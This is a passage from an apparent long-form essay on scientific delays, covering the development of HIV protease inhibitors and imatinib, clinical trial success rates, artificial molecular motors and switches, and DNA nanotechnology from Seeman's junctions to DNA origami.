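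One of these, A-77003, was potent but had to be given by continuous intravenous infusion, and Abbott abandoned it. Protease inhibitors tended to have this trouble because they imitated pieces of protein, which the body readily breaks down. Saquinavir had the same problem. *Saquinavir* gives the drug's IC₅₀ against the virus in cells as 1 to 30 nanomolar, but its oral bioavailability as only about 4%, which means that some 24 milligrams of a 600-milligram dose reached the bloodstream. Human serum also weakened the drug about fourfold in laboratory tests.

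The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 despite its poor absorption. Roche later brought out a soft capsule that improved absorption, but the lasting solution was to combine saquinavir with another protease inhibitor, Abbott's ritonavir. Ritonavir, which was not designed for this purpose, blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down saquinavir, so a small dose of ritonavir raises the level of saquinavir.

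The other difficulty was resistance. An untreated patient produces around ten billion virus particles a day, and the virus makes an error about once in every 30,000 letters it copies, so nearly every possible single-letter change appears somewhere in the body each day. In patients taking saquinavir, viruses with a change at position 48 or 90 of the protease gene outcompeted the others. Treatment with several drugs at once makes resistance much harder to develop, because a virus needs several changes together. Protease inhibitors made such combinations practical from 1996, and in the United States the death rate from HIV fell by almost half the following year.

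Chemists could have foreseen that HIV would become resistant to protease inhibitors, since it had already become resistant to zidovudine, the first AIDS drug. It was harder to predict which mutations would matter, and one that did, at position 90, is outside the active site. Chemists designed darunavir, which the FDA approved in 2006, to deal with resistance by bonding to the protease's backbone, which stays much the same when a mutation swaps one amino acid for another. Darunavir binds at 5 to 10 picomolar (0.005 to 0.01 nanomolar).

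### Imatinib and the wrong explanation

In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed that cells from patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia had one abnormally short chromosome. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. According to *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation*, in 1982 researchers found the gene formed at the join, and in 1990 they showed that it causes the disease in mice. During the 1980s others established that the gene's product, BCR-ABL, is a *kinase*, a protein that controls other proteins by attaching phosphate taken from a small molecule called ATP. BCR-ABL does this constantly, so the cells keep multiplying.

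This work on the cause took 30 years, and most of it needed methods that did not exist in 1960. Rowley, for example, relied on stains that give each chromosome a pattern of bands.

Nicholas Lydon and Alex Matter started looking for kinase inhibitors at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in the mid-1980s, before the mouse experiments. In *Attacking cancer at its foundation*, Lydon (2009) says that many people expected them to fail. This was reasonable, because all kinases bind ATP in a similar pocket, so a molecule that blocked one might block all of the about 500 kinases in humans. Lydon hoped that the amino acids around the pocket differed enough between kinases for a molecule to block them selectively.

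The team first had to produce pure kinases to test compounds on, and for years it found mainly inhibitors of the wrong kinase. The useful hit came in the early 1990s from colleagues working on inflammation, who were after an inhibitor of yet another one, protein kinase C. It was weak and unselective. Jürg Zimmermann and his co-workers then changed it piece by piece:

1. A pyridyl group (a ring containing nitrogen) made the compound more active in cells.
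2. A benzamide group gave it some activity against ABL, the kinase part of BCR-ABL, and against a kinase called the PDGF receptor.
3. A single methyl group abolished the activity against protein kinase C and strengthened the activity against the other two.
4. A piperazine group made the compound dissolve better and improved its absorption from the gut.

*Past, present, and future of Bcr-Abl inhibitors* reports that the chemists also added a spacer, because attaching the piperazine directly would have created a fragment that might cause mutations.

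For much of imatinib's development, the chemists were optimising the series against the PDGF receptor, not aiming at leukaemia. Druker and Lydon (2000) report that the strongest compounds all turned out to block ABL as well. The chemists chose each change based on measurements of which earlier changes had helped, not on the shape of the protein, which nobody knew.

In 1993 the oncologist Brian Druker asked Lydon for a BCR-ABL inhibitor. Imatinib was the best of the compounds he received. It reduced the number of leukaemic colonies growing from patients' cells by 92 to 98% and had little effect on normal colonies.

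In January 2000, Druker and Lydon proposed an explanation for why imatinib spared other kinases. They had fitted the drug into a model of ABL based on the crystal structure of a related kinase, and the fit seemed to account for much of the selectivity. Lydon later called this idea "completely wrong". In September 2000, *Structural mechanism for STI-571 inhibition of Abelson tyrosine kinase*, by Schindler, Bornmann and colleagues, reported a crystal structure of ABL with a close relative of imatinib. The compound held the enzyme in its inactive form, with a loop of the protein folded into a different position. Imatinib is selective because kinases differ more from one another in their inactive forms than in their active ones.

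The model of January 2000 was wrong even though it accounted for what its builders already knew, which is a reason to be wary of explanations made after the fact. Nagar, Bornmann and colleagues reported the structure with imatinib itself in *Crystal structures of the kinase domain of c-Abl* (2002), a year after the drug went on sale.

### From a promising compound to a patient

Ciba-Geigy began formal preclinical work on imatinib in early 1994, and the first trial patient took it in June 1998. According to Lydon, the company had planned to give the drug by infusion, but it came out of solution during tests in animals. He considers this lucky because it forced a switch to a pill. Dogs on long-term doses then developed liver and kidney problems, so the company ran further studies in rats and monkeys to find a safe starting dose.

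The other delays were commercial. The disease is rare, and managers doubted that a drug for it would be profitable. In 1997 Ciba-Geigy was merging with Sandoz to form Novartis, which caused further delay, and Lydon left the company. In *Perspectives on the development of imatinib and the future of cancer research*, Druker describes lobbying his remaining contacts there on behalf of patients who had run out of treatments. Neither man says how many months each obstacle added, so we can't divide the four years between toxicity, formulation and commercial hesitation.

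In the trial, blood counts returned to normal in 98% of patients in the early phase of the disease who took at least 300 milligrams of imatinib a day. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the first dose. Druker puts five-year survival at 89%, compared with less than half with earlier treatments.

The table divides the three histories into stages. The stages overlap, because chemists usually started before biologists had finished.

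| Drug | Finding the cause | Designing the molecule | Testing in animals and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captopril | 1934–73, from the link between renin and high blood pressure to the first patients on teprotide | 1968–75, of which the last 18 months followed the idea for captopril | 1975–81, about 5½ years |
| Saquinavir | 1981–88, from the first reports of AIDS to proof that the virus needs its protease | 1985–90 at most | 1990–95, over 5 years |
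| Imatinib | 1960–90, from the short chromosome to leukaemia in mice | Mid-1980s to 1993 | 1994–2001, about 7 years |

None of the three fits the label "structure-based" well. Captopril's design was based on the structure of another enzyme, and saquinavir's mostly on its target's resemblance to related enzymes and the mechanism of the reaction. Imatinib came from screening. *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*, a 2026 review, presents imatinib as a landmark of rational drug design, but notes that the structural explanation came afterwards. "Rational drug design" is a fair description of how the target was chosen, since that choice rested on excellent evidence, but not of how the molecule was found.

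A perfect structure of ABL in 1985 might have saved several years in the search for imatinib, but only if it showed the inactive form, and no one had a crystal structure of any kinase until 1991. The findings needed to design captopril had all been published by 1973, so a better designer could have saved at most a year or two on the last step.

### How long trials take and how often they fail

Trials in people normally have three phases. Phase 1 looks at safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a standard treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of them. The American trade association BIO and two data companies published a widely used set of figures in 2021, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, which covers 2011 to 2020:

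- 52% of drugs in phase 1 went on to phase 2.
- 28.9% of those in phase 2 went on to phase 3.
- 57.8% of those in phase 3 led to an application for approval.
- Regulators approved 90.6% of the applications.

Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives 7.9%, or about one drug in 13. The successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, with 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years in the three phases and 1.3 years in review. In 2019, Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo at MIT used a larger database and estimated the overall success rate at 13.8%. The results differ partly because the two groups treated drugs with missing records differently. Both estimates were lower for cancer drugs, at 5.3% in the first analysis and 3.4% in the MIT one.

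Some of these failures are business decisions, and teprotide would count as one, although it lowered blood pressure. But drugs are most likely to fail in phase 2, which is usually the first real test of whether blocking the target helps sick people. A molecule that fits its target perfectly will still fail if the target is the wrong one. All three drugs started with unusually strong evidence that their targets were the right ones. Teprotide had already worked in patients, HIV without its protease could not infect cells, and BCR-ABL was enough to give mice leukaemia. Few diseases offer evidence this clear. Druker and Lydon warned that a single faulty kinase rarely explains a cancer.

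The size of the effect also matters. To detect a difference reliably, a trial needs very roughly

16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

patients in each group, where *p* is the average success rate and *d* is the difference between the groups. Raising the success rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 patients per group to detect, but raising it from 50% to 90% takes about 20. Imatinib worked so well that the FDA first approved it on trials with no comparison group at all.

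### Why urgent need shortened review

In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. In 1992 the agency introduced *accelerated approval* for serious diseases without good treatments. A company could now win approval using a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that probably predicts benefit, and confirm the benefit after the drug was on sale. For HIV these measurements were the amount of virus in the blood and the number of certain immune cells, which change within weeks, so they gave results far sooner than counting deaths would have.

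The argument for doing this depends on what happens to patients who wait. Someone with advanced AIDS in 1995 had little to lose from a drug with unknown long-term effects. Most people with high blood pressure in 1981 felt well, had other treatments available, and might take the new pill for decades. That was good reason to ask for more evidence, however skillfully the drug was designed.

The FDA reviewed the HIV protease inhibitors saquinavir in 97 days, ritonavir in 72 and indinavir in 42. Imatinib took less than three months. Indinavir's review was shorter, although OncLive's *Making Oncology History* calls imatinib's an all-time record. Cutting a review from 15 months to three saves only a year out of ten. Using a surrogate endpoint instead of survival saved more time. Patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia typically lived three to five years on the older treatments, so a trial that waited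 to compare survival could have lasted well into the 2000s. On imatinib, blood counts usually returned to normal within three weeks, and doctors could check for the abnormal chromosome directly.

Faster approval means that people know less about a drug when it goes on sale. The first version of saquinavir reached pharmacies with 4% bioavailability, and its makers spent years fixing that. Still, it is hard to argue that they should have waited, given how many people were dying.

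Other delays don't protect anyone. In 2009, Druker cited research showing that a cancer trial could take up to two and a half years to go from first plan to first patient, and that 30% of trials at most academic medical centres never enrolled anyone. He had got imatinib into his laboratory in six weeks, and thought it might never have arrived if his university had insisted on negotiating for royalties.

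## Artificial molecular motors and switches

In a molecular motor, one part turns around another, or travels along it, and keeps moving in the same direction as long as it has energy. Chemists made the first artificial one in 1999. Laboratories have since used such motors to turn microscopic rods and shrink pieces of gel, but the chemists who make them still say practical uses are in the future.

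Many of these machines have interlocked parts. A *catenane* consists of rings linked like those of a chain. A *rotaxane* is a ring on an axle whose ends are too bulky for the ring to slip off. No chemical bond joins the ring to the axle, so the ring can slide. A *shuttle* is a rotaxane whose ring moves back and forth between two stations, the places on the axle where it tends to rest. A *switch* is a molecule that a chemist can move from one state to another and back, for example by adding acid and then neutralising it. A *motor* moves repeatedly in one direction.

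Kay and Leigh (2015) point out in *Rise of the Molecular Machines* that most of the "motor-molecules" of the 1990s and 2000s were really switches, which undid their own work each time they reset. A switch might raise a tiny load as its ring moves from one station to a second, but the ring has to go back before it can lift again. If it returns by the same path with the load still attached, the load comes down by as much as it went up, and the work over the whole cycle is zero. A wheel avoids this because a full turn brings it back to its starting position without reversing.

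### Moving in one direction by chance

In 2006 Fraser Stoddart and his colleagues described a light-driven shuttle that moved its ring about a thousand times a second. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2016* (2016) gives its estimated power as 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. Each stroke therefore delivered 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about seven times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. But a small molecule in a liquid exchanges roughly its thermal energy, 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, with its neighbours every 10⁻¹³ seconds. That is 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts in random directions, about a billion times the shuttle's power.

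The machine also cannot coast between pushes because, as *Collective Molecular Machines* notes, inertia is negligible at this size. A part a nanometre across stops within about 10⁻¹³ seconds of the end of a push, before it has moved the width of an atom.

A ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch to stop it from turning back, cannot use random thermal motion to turn in one direction if everything is at the same temperature. In 1963 the physicist Richard Feynman analysed an imaginary ratchet small enough for collisions with gas molecules to turn it. Its catch has to be just as delicate, so thermal motion also makes it jump open at the wrong moments, and the wheel turns backwards as often as forwards. Ross Kelly's group at Boston College built molecular ratchets in the 1990s and found no preferred direction of rotation.

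A *Brownian ratchet* (Brownian motion is the random movement of small objects in a fluid) avoids the problem by using energy to stop the moving part from slipping back, rather than to push it forward. *An Autonomous Chemically Fuelled Small-Molecule Motor* (Wilson, Solà and colleagues, 2016) describes one that Leigh's group in Manchester built from a catenane. A small ring moves around a larger one, its track. The track has two stations, A and B, on opposite sides, and two gates between them. A gate is closed when a bulky group is attached to it. The fuel supplies these groups, and a base in the same solution removes them.

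1. Both gates are closed, and the small ring is trapped at station A.
2. The base removes the group at gate 1, which is close to A. How fast it does this does not depend on where the ring is.
3. The ring now hops between A and B through gate 1, hundreds of times a second by the team's estimate, with no useful preference for either direction.
4. A fuel molecule closes gate 1 again. A ring at A gets in its way, so it reacts faster when the ring is at B. About four times out of five, the ring is at B when the gate closes.
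5. Later the base opens gate 2, which is close to B. By the same reasoning, the ring usually ends up at A, having gone the rest of the way round.

The fuel's energy goes into closing the gate at a favourable moment, and nothing pushes the ring at any stage. *Simulating a Chemically-Fueled Molecular Motor with Nonequilibrium Molecular Dynamics* (2021) imitates the motor with two interlocking rings of simple particles, so the principle does not depend on this chemistry.

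Wilson and colleagues calculate that the ring makes three net turns for every ten fuel molecules that react with the track. This seems to assume that the useful gate always opens, but the two gates are equally likely to open. If gate 2 opens while the ring is at A, the ring usually ends up back at A. One fuel molecule therefore gives an average of (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3 of a half-turn, and ten give one and a half full turns.

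The motor took about 12 hours to make one net turn. In that time the pump delivered about 29 fuel molecules per motor, several times what the motor could have used. The motor speeds up the breakdown of its fuel only slightly, so much of the fuel breaks down without reacting with the track.

### From linked rings to motors

Chemists were writing about interlocked rings by the 1950s. In 1960 Edel Wasserman made the first catenane, a molecule of interlocked rings, by closing long chains into rings in a solution full of other rings, hoping that a few chains would be threaded through another ring as they closed. The yield was 0.0001%. According to the magazine Chemistry in Australia, chemists had no real interest in this because the product had no valuable properties.

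In 1983, Jean-Pierre Sauvage's group in Strasbourg developed a way to link two molecular rings that relied much less on chance than earlier methods. They used a copper ion to hold a crescent-shaped piece in place through a finished ring, then closed the crescent into a second ring and removed the copper. The yield was 42%.

In 1991 Pier Lucio Anelli, Neil Spencer and Stoddart, then at Sheffield, made the first shuttle. Its two stations were identical, so nobody could control where the ring went, but they predicted that such control would make "molecular machines" possible. 1991 is therefore a reasonable date for the concept of a rotaxane machine. In 1994 Stoddart, Angel Kaifer and their co-workers demonstrated this control in a shuttle with two different stations. The positively charged ring sits mainly at the station that contains nitrogen. Adding acid gives that station a positive charge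 too, and the ring moves to the other one. Neutralising the acid brings the ring back along the same path, which makes the shuttle a switch.

In 1999 two papers in the same issue of *Nature* described molecules that rotate in one direction. Kelly's group used a sequence of chemical reactions to turn part of a molecule through 120°, but never managed a full turn. Ben Feringa's group in Groningen used light to make full turns. Their molecule has two halves joined by a double bond, and the halves are so crowded that the molecule is twisted. Light swings one half around the bond and leaves the molecule strained. Thermal motion then lets the crowded parts slip past each other, which relieves the strain and makes the reverse step unlikely. Repeating both steps completes the turn. The molecule keeps turning as long as it is lit and warm enough.

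By 2014, the thermal steps in a redesigned light-driven motor were fast enough to allow more than 12 million turns a second. The motor turns far more slowly under ordinary lamps, because it must also absorb light successfully twice per turn, and the lamps don't supply each molecule with nearly enough light for 24 million successful absorptions a second. *More efficient molecular motor widens potential applications* (Fransen, 2024) reports that only 2% of the photons absorbed by the first-generation motor drove its rotation before a recent redesign. A full turn therefore took about 100 absorbed photons.

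Stoddart and the chemist James Heath spent about ten years connecting rotaxane switches to silicon electronics, and in 2007 they produced a 160,000-bit memory with a density of about 10¹¹ bits per square centimetre. Each bit was a few hundred rotaxanes between two crossed wires. One voltage moved the rings, which changed how well the molecules conducted, and a lower voltage read the result without changing it. Many bits were defective, and the researchers had to identify them by testing and work around them in software. Kay and Leigh thought electronics was an odd use for the switches, because electrons in a semiconductor move billions of times faster than a ring on an axle.

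In 2013 Leigh's group reported a rotaxane that makes peptides, or short proteins. Its axle carries three amino acids in a fixed order, each blocking the ring's path. An arm on the ring picks up the first and adds it to a growing chain, which lets the ring move on to the next, so the order on the axle sets the order in the peptide. About 10¹⁸ of these machines working at once made a few milligrams of peptide. Adding one amino acid took about 12 hours, whereas a ribosome, which does this job in cells, adds around 20 a second. Each machine can run only once because the ring removes the amino acids from the axle.

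The 2016 motor was the first small synthetic molecule that kept turning on chemical fuel without someone changing the conditions at each step. In 2022 the same laboratory reported a much simpler, 26-atom motor, in which two flat rings turn about the single bond between them. The fuel forms a temporary bridge between the rings, which water then breaks. The fuel and an additive each come in left- and right-handed forms. One form of each favours rotation in one direction, and swapping both for their opposites reverses it. More than 97% of the fuel consumed reacts with the motor, a great improvement on the 2016 design, but Chemistry World reported that the new motor still goes the wrong way once every three or four turns.

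| Motor | Source of energy | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Feringa's fast version, 2014 | Light | Under a ten-millionth of a second at best |
| Catenane motor, 2016 | Chemical fuel | About 12 hours |
| 26-atom motor, 2022 | Chemical fuel | About 3 hours |
| Dual motor, 2025 | Chemical fuel | Roughly 2 minutes |
| ATP synthase, a motor in living cells | Flow of hydrogen ions | About a hundredth of a second |

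The figure of two minutes for the dual motor is inferred from its speed relative to the 2022 motor, which took three hours. In *A Catalysis-Driven Dual Molecular Motor*, Wang, Olivieri and colleagues (2025) joined two of the small motors so that their ends turn in opposite directions. They report that the dual motor works 90 times faster than the 2022 motor did in its original conditions. Under identical conditions it was only seven times faster, and the remaining factor of 13 came from running the reaction differently.

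### What the motors can do by late 2026

Motors can produce a visible effect when very large numbers of them are built into a gel. Nicolas Giuseppone's group in Strasbourg did this in 2015 with Feringa's type of motor. *Artificial molecular machines* describes how the motors twisted the gel's polymer chains around each other under ultraviolet light and the gel shrank.

Wang, Borsley and colleagues (2025), in *Transducing chemical energy through catalysis by an artificial molecular motor*, did the same with chemical fuel. They attached polymer chains to a version of the 26-atom motor and cut the resulting gel into squares a centimetre wide. Once fuelled, a square shrank to about 70% of its original volume over seven days. Each motor consumed about 25 fuel molecules and made around five turns. The gel did not shrink when the chemists disabled the motors, or when they used fuel with no handedness,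 which the motors break down without turning in a preferred direction. These controls make it unlikely that the chemicals alone shrank the gel.

Fuel of the opposite handedness unwound the chains, and the gel swelled from 61% to 81% of its original size in five hours. The motors then wound the chains the other way, and the gel shrank to 62% after about 60 hours, according to *Recent Advancements in Information Ratchet Design*. The experiment showed that a synthetic motor can use a chemical reaction to work against a load, as muscle proteins do. The gel is far too slow to serve as an artificial muscle, and it operates in a mixture of water and the solvent dioxane.

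Light-driven motors have improved too. Sheng, Van Beek and colleagues (2025) explain in *General strategy for boosting the performance of speed-tunable rotary molecular motors* that applications call for a motor that uses light efficiently, works with visible light, is easy to make and comes in a range of speeds. Combining these properties in one molecule has been difficult. Some of the same chemists have since made motors that respond to ambient sunlight, even inside a solid polymer. The University of Warsaw (2026) says these "may find applications" in light-responsive materials.

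Science in Poland reports that the sunlight motors have surpassed nature in efficiency. That probably refers to the share of absorbed light that produces rotation. Another measure of efficiency is how regularly a motor turns for the energy it uses. To keep the spread in the number of turns to 10% of the average, any steadily running motor of this kind must release at least 2/0.1², or 200, times the thermal energy as heat. *Limits on the Precision of Catenane Molecular Motors* (2023) finds that biological motors operate orders of magnitude closer to this limit than artificial ones.

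In medicine, researchers reported in 2017 that light-driven motors could open the membranes of living cells. In catalysis, Jiaobing Wang and Feringa used a motor in 2011 to change which of two mirror-image products a catalyst mainly makes. The catalyst only needs the motor to move from one position to the next. The researchers attributed the membrane result to fast rotation, because molecules that turned slowly or not at all did not open membranes in the same way. Several devices from 2026 are also at an early stage:

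- Biswas, Özçelik and colleagues (2026), in *A supercharged molecular motor operating by constitutional alteration and proton transfer*, use a motor that retains an unusual amount of the energy in the light it absorbs to store solar energy, though only at low temperature.
- A single-molecule rotor from the Weizmann Institute turns when a current passes through it, and its rotation can raise the current up to a hundredfold. It works between two gold tips in a very cold vacuum chamber, and The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists create a molecular Archimedes screw that turns electric current into rotation* calls it a prototype.
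- A group in Prague used a light-driven motor as a brake on a neighbouring rotor. The slowdown of about 300,000 times is a calculated figure, and the chemists did not directly observe the full cycle under conditions that resolved the slower rotor, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists use light to control random motion inside molecules*.
- An artificial protein called Tumbleweed takes steps along a strand of DNA. Technology Networks' *Lab-Built Protein Motor Mimics Motion of Cellular Machinery* explains that researchers still have to change the surrounding solution to control each step.

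None of these is a product. A company could be using a molecular motor without announcing it, but I found no sign of that in the published work. Rotaxanes themselves have reached the market. Chemists in Tokyo developed polymers whose chains run through linked rings, and a Japanese company has sold them for scratch-resistant coatings. The rings slide along the chains and spread out the stress. They move only when something pulls on the material, so it needs no switch or motor.

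### Why it has taken so long

The first part of the wait is explained by how hard catenanes were to synthesize. The yield in 1960 was one in a million, too low for anyone to do much with them. The first controllable shuttle came only 11 years after Sauvage's template method.

It explains much less of what came later. Chemists had made close relatives of the 26-atom motor by 2000, as an exercise in separating mirror-image molecules. Carbodiimides, the compounds that fuel the motor, were already common laboratory reagents. Someone who knew what to look for could probably have built this motor 15 or 20 years earlier. The delay is a good example of a dormant period and of design-limited time.

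Kay and Leigh attribute much of the delay to chemists ignoring theory. Physicists had worked out a range of ratchet mechanisms in the 1980s and 1990s, but chemists did not appreciate them until the mid-2000s. Leigh has a stake in this account because his group was the first to design a molecular machine from ratchet theory, a catenane motor of 2003–04. The dates do support him, though, and chemists might have saved several years by reading the physics earlier.

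Feringa's group did not use ratchet theory to design the motor it built in 1999. A chemically fuelled motor that ran by itself came 12 years after Leigh's first ratchet. The theory requires the opening and closing of a gate to depend differently on where the ring is, but it does not identify a pair of reactions that will do this in one flask. Wilson and colleagues tried several fuels on simpler molecules before they settled on one. *Structural Influence of the Chemical Fueling System*, from 2025, notes that most artificial small-molecule motors still need light, several separate chemical steps for each turn, or conditions that someone keeps changing.

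Another difficulty was putting the motion to use, which Fransen describes as a challenge for light-driven motors. Yet chemists have done it repeatedly, at least on a small scale. In 2005 Leigh's group used a layer of rotaxanes to move a drop of liquid uphill, and Stoddart's group bent a tiny gold beam by about 35 nanometres. In 2006, seven years after the first motor, Feringa's group used motors in a liquid crystal to turn a glass rod thousands of times their size. Keeping such motion going is harder. The molecular walkers that Kay and Leigh describe could take only a few steps on a short track, and the fuelled gel stops shrinking when the twisted chains pull back as hard as the motors can turn.

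The lack of a suitable use probably matters most now. Kay and Leigh wrote in 2015 that few artificial machines did anything useful that ordinary chemistry could not. The rotaxane memory had to compete with silicon, and the peptide machine with automated synthesisers that laboratories had been using for decades. A chemist who wants the other mirror-image product can usually use a different off-the-shelf catalyst. Heat or a change of solvent will shrink many gels in much less than a week. Motors in living cells do some things better than anything else can, such as carrying cargo along a chosen route, but they do so with thousands of other parts already in place. A faster motor would help with some of the newer ideas, such as materials that respond to sunlight, but it would not have created demand for the memory or the peptide machine.

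## DNA nanotechnology from Seeman's 1982 proposal to working devices

DNA structures are much easier to make than catenanes, which can take a chemist years because each new one needs its own synthesis. A researcher can order DNA strands by sequence from a supplier's website and receive them within days. In 1982 Nadrian Seeman, a crystallographer at the State University of New York at Albany, proposed building DNA frameworks that would hold proteins in place so he could determine their structures. Nobody has yet done quite that, but a German company sells DNA structures as rulers for testing microscopes, and other DNA structures have carried drugs and vaccines in mice.

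### Base pairing and branched DNA

A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, usually written A, T, G and C. Two strands wind into a double helix about 2 nanometres wide if their letters match, with A opposite T and G opposite C. If one strand extends a few letters past the other, the overhang, called a *sticky end*, can pair with a matching overhang on another helix. Biologists have joined pieces of DNA this way since the early 1970s.

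A sticky end six bases long can have 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences, which form about 2,000 matching pairs. A designer can therefore put many different joints in one solution and expect each end to pair with its match. Seeman, in *Structural DNA Nanotechnology*, adds that the joint is ordinary double helix, so the designer knows its shape in advance. For most other biological molecules that stick together, researchers have to determine a crystal structure to learn how they fit.

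Helices joined end to end only make a longer helix, so a framework needs branches. Cells briefly make branched DNA when two chromosomes exchange pieces. Four strands meet at the branch, called a *Holliday junction*, and pair to form four double-helical arms. The branch point slides because the arms have matching sequences, so a pair of letters can separate in one arm and re-form in another. Seeman realised that if the arms had unrelated sequences, any slide would put mismatched letters opposite each other, so the branch point would stay in place.

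Seeman badly needed a new way to make crystals. X-ray crystallography requires a vast number of copies of a molecule lined up in the same direction, and many proteins don't line up by themselves. By 1980 he was in the fourth of his five probationary years at Albany and had not crystallised anything of interest. That September he went to the campus pub to think about six-armed DNA junctions and remembered an M. C. Escher woodcut of fish arranged in regular rows in three dimensions. Each fish's head, tail and four fins matched the six arms of a junction. Junctions with the right sticky ends might arrange themselves the same way, and proteins attached inside the framework would then all face in the same direction. The concept is dated here to 1982, when he published the proposal, although by his own account he had the idea two years earlier.

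### Twenty-seven years to a crystal

Kallenbach, Ma and Seeman reported the first fixed junction in 1983, one year after Seeman's proposal, in *An immobile nucleic acid junction constructed from oligonucleotides*. In 1991 Junghuei Chen and Seeman made a cube whose edges are double helices. A closed ring of DNA runs around each of the six faces and links with the rings around the neighbouring faces, which makes the cube a catenane. Chen and Seeman had no picture of the cube, so they tested its structure by cutting it with enzymes and checking that the fragments were the ones a cube would give.

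The branch points now stayed in place, but the arms were flexible. *The biological applications of DNA nanomaterials* explains that this made junctions with several arms unsuitable as building blocks for a regular lattice. Seeman's group found a stiffer building block, the double crossover, in which two helices lie side by side and strands cross between them at two places. In 1998 the group and Erik Winfree, who wanted to compute with DNA tiles, made flat crystals from double crossovers.

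Building in three dimensions required another piece, a triangle designed by Chengde Mao's group at Purdue University, in which three helices pass over and under one another and so brace the shape. Zheng, Birktoft and colleagues joined such triangles by sticky ends only two letters long (*From Molecular to Macroscopic via the Rational Design of a Self-Assembled 3D DNA Crystal*, 2009). Chemistry World's *DNA triangles have been designed that self-assemble into three-dimensional, macro-sized crystals* reported that the crystals were about a quarter of a millimetre across and that the team had made nine kinds, with holes of different sizes.

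Much of the 27 years went into finding pieces that were stiff enough. Researchers could use the base-pairing rules to predict which strands would join, but not how far the joint would bend. A double crossover is essentially two junctions side by side, and Seeman's group could make junctions from 1983, so knowing from the start that single junctions were too floppy might have saved several years. The field was also short of people, with few laboratories apart from Seeman's building anything out of DNA for most of the 1980s.

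The 2009 crystals had empty holes. Later ones have held small molecules, but Li, Siraj and colleagues write in *Crystallographic Study of DNA T‐Junction via Crystal Engineering* (2025) that the original goal of arranging large biological molecules "remains elusive". Arranging them this way requires holes that are big enough, guest molecules that all sit in the same position and direction, and a crystal that stays regular enough to give a clear X-ray pattern.

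Li and colleagues added a side arm of DNA, 6 or 11 base pairs long, to the triangle. All six versions crystallised under the same conditions, which supports Seeman's argument that a DNA framework would spare crystallographers the usual search for crystallisation conditions. The resolution was 6.1 to 7.2 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), enough to see which way the arm pointed, but crystallographers generally want about 3 ångströms or better to place the atoms of an unknown protein. A DNA arm is also far easier to attach at a known angle than a protein is.

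Other methods have taken over some of the work Seeman planned for DNA crystals. Since about 2013, better electron microscopes have let biologists determine the structures of many large proteins without a crystal. DNA helped determine one protein structure in 2011, when James Chou's group at Harvard used DNA nanotubes to line up a mitochondrial protein in solution and studied it by nuclear magnetic resonance. The nanotubes held the protein in a known direction, as Seeman had intended his crystals to do.

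### How DNA origami works

In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech published a method he called *DNA origami*, which folds one long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape. His examples, about 100 nanometres across, included a star and a smiling face. The long strand, or *scaffold*, was the 7,249-letter genome of M13, a virus that infects bacteria. Virus genomes are convenient because, as *A single strand* notes, errors in chemical synthesis build up as the strand gets longer. If each letter had a 99% chance of joining correctly, fewer than one in 10³¹ strands would reach 7,249 letters.

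The temperatures and quantities below come from *Reusing excess staple oligonucleotides for economical production of DNA origami* (Isinelli, Wintersinger and colleagues, 2025). The team used a slightly longer scaffold to make a block for carrying vaccines.

1. The designer fills the shape with parallel helices and routes the scaffold back and forth through all of them.
2. A computer program works out about 200 short strands called *staples*, typically some 30 to 40 letters long. Each staple matches two or more stretches of scaffold that are far apart along the strand but side by side in the finished shape.
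3. The researcher mixes the scaffold with five to 20 times as much of each staple, in water containing magnesium. DNA is negatively charged, and the positive magnesium ions let the helices pack closely.
4. Heating to 80°C for 15 minutes separates strands that have paired by accident.
5. The mixture then cools from 50°C to 40°C over 18 hours. One part of a staple binds to the scaffold, and the other part catches a distant stretch and pulls it in. Each fold brings more matching stretches together, so the next staples bind more easily.
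6. A polymer makes the finished structures clump so that a centrifuge can collect them, while the unused staples stay in the liquid.

A 40-millilitre batch contains about 10¹⁵ scaffolds, all folding at once.

William Shih's group at Harvard extended the method to solid three-dimensional shapes in 2009 by stacking the helices in a honeycomb pattern. Folding took about a week, and at best 44% of the scaffold ended up in well-formed objects. Three years later, Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich found that each object folds within a narrow range of temperatures. Some objects held in that range folded within minutes, with yields close to 100%. A few cheap experiments would have found the right temperature in 2009, though it had not yet been published.

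### Why nobody folded DNA sooner

The scaffold was available long before 2006. Biologists had sequenced M13 by 1980, and the version Rothemund used dates from the mid-1980s. Machines could make short strands by then too, but the strands were expensive. The staples for one shape contain about 7,000 letters. At several dollars a letter, a plausible price around 1990, a single attempt would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, a lot to risk on an untested method. By 2000 the cost had probably fallen to a few thousand. Rothemund viewed his shapes with an atomic force microscope, a tool that could image DNA reliably by the mid-1990s.

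By then habit was probably a bigger obstacle than price. People who built with tiles purified their strands and measured them out in equal amounts, because if a tile needs four strands and one is 10% short, a tenth of the tiles will be incomplete. But staples bind mainly to the scaffold, so a surplus does little harm and makes it more likely that every place gets filled.

Purity also matters less. Isinelli and colleagues estimate that about a third of the strands in a batch of 42-letter staples are too short (0.99⁴¹ is 0.66), but the scaffold preferentially takes up the full-length ones. Someone used to working with tiles would have expected 200 unpurified strands, mixed in rough proportions, to assemble badly.

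Other researchers were getting close to Rothemund's method. In 2003 a group at Duke University used a long strand to line up tiles in a chosen order, and in 2004 Shih and two colleagues folded a strand of about 1,700 letters into an octahedron using five short ones. Rothemund's advance was to use a ready-made virus genome and hold all of it in place with staples. A laboratory that had received his instructions in 1995 could probably have followed them within a year. About ten years of the delay were therefore design-limited, since the method relied only on base pairing and materials already on sale.

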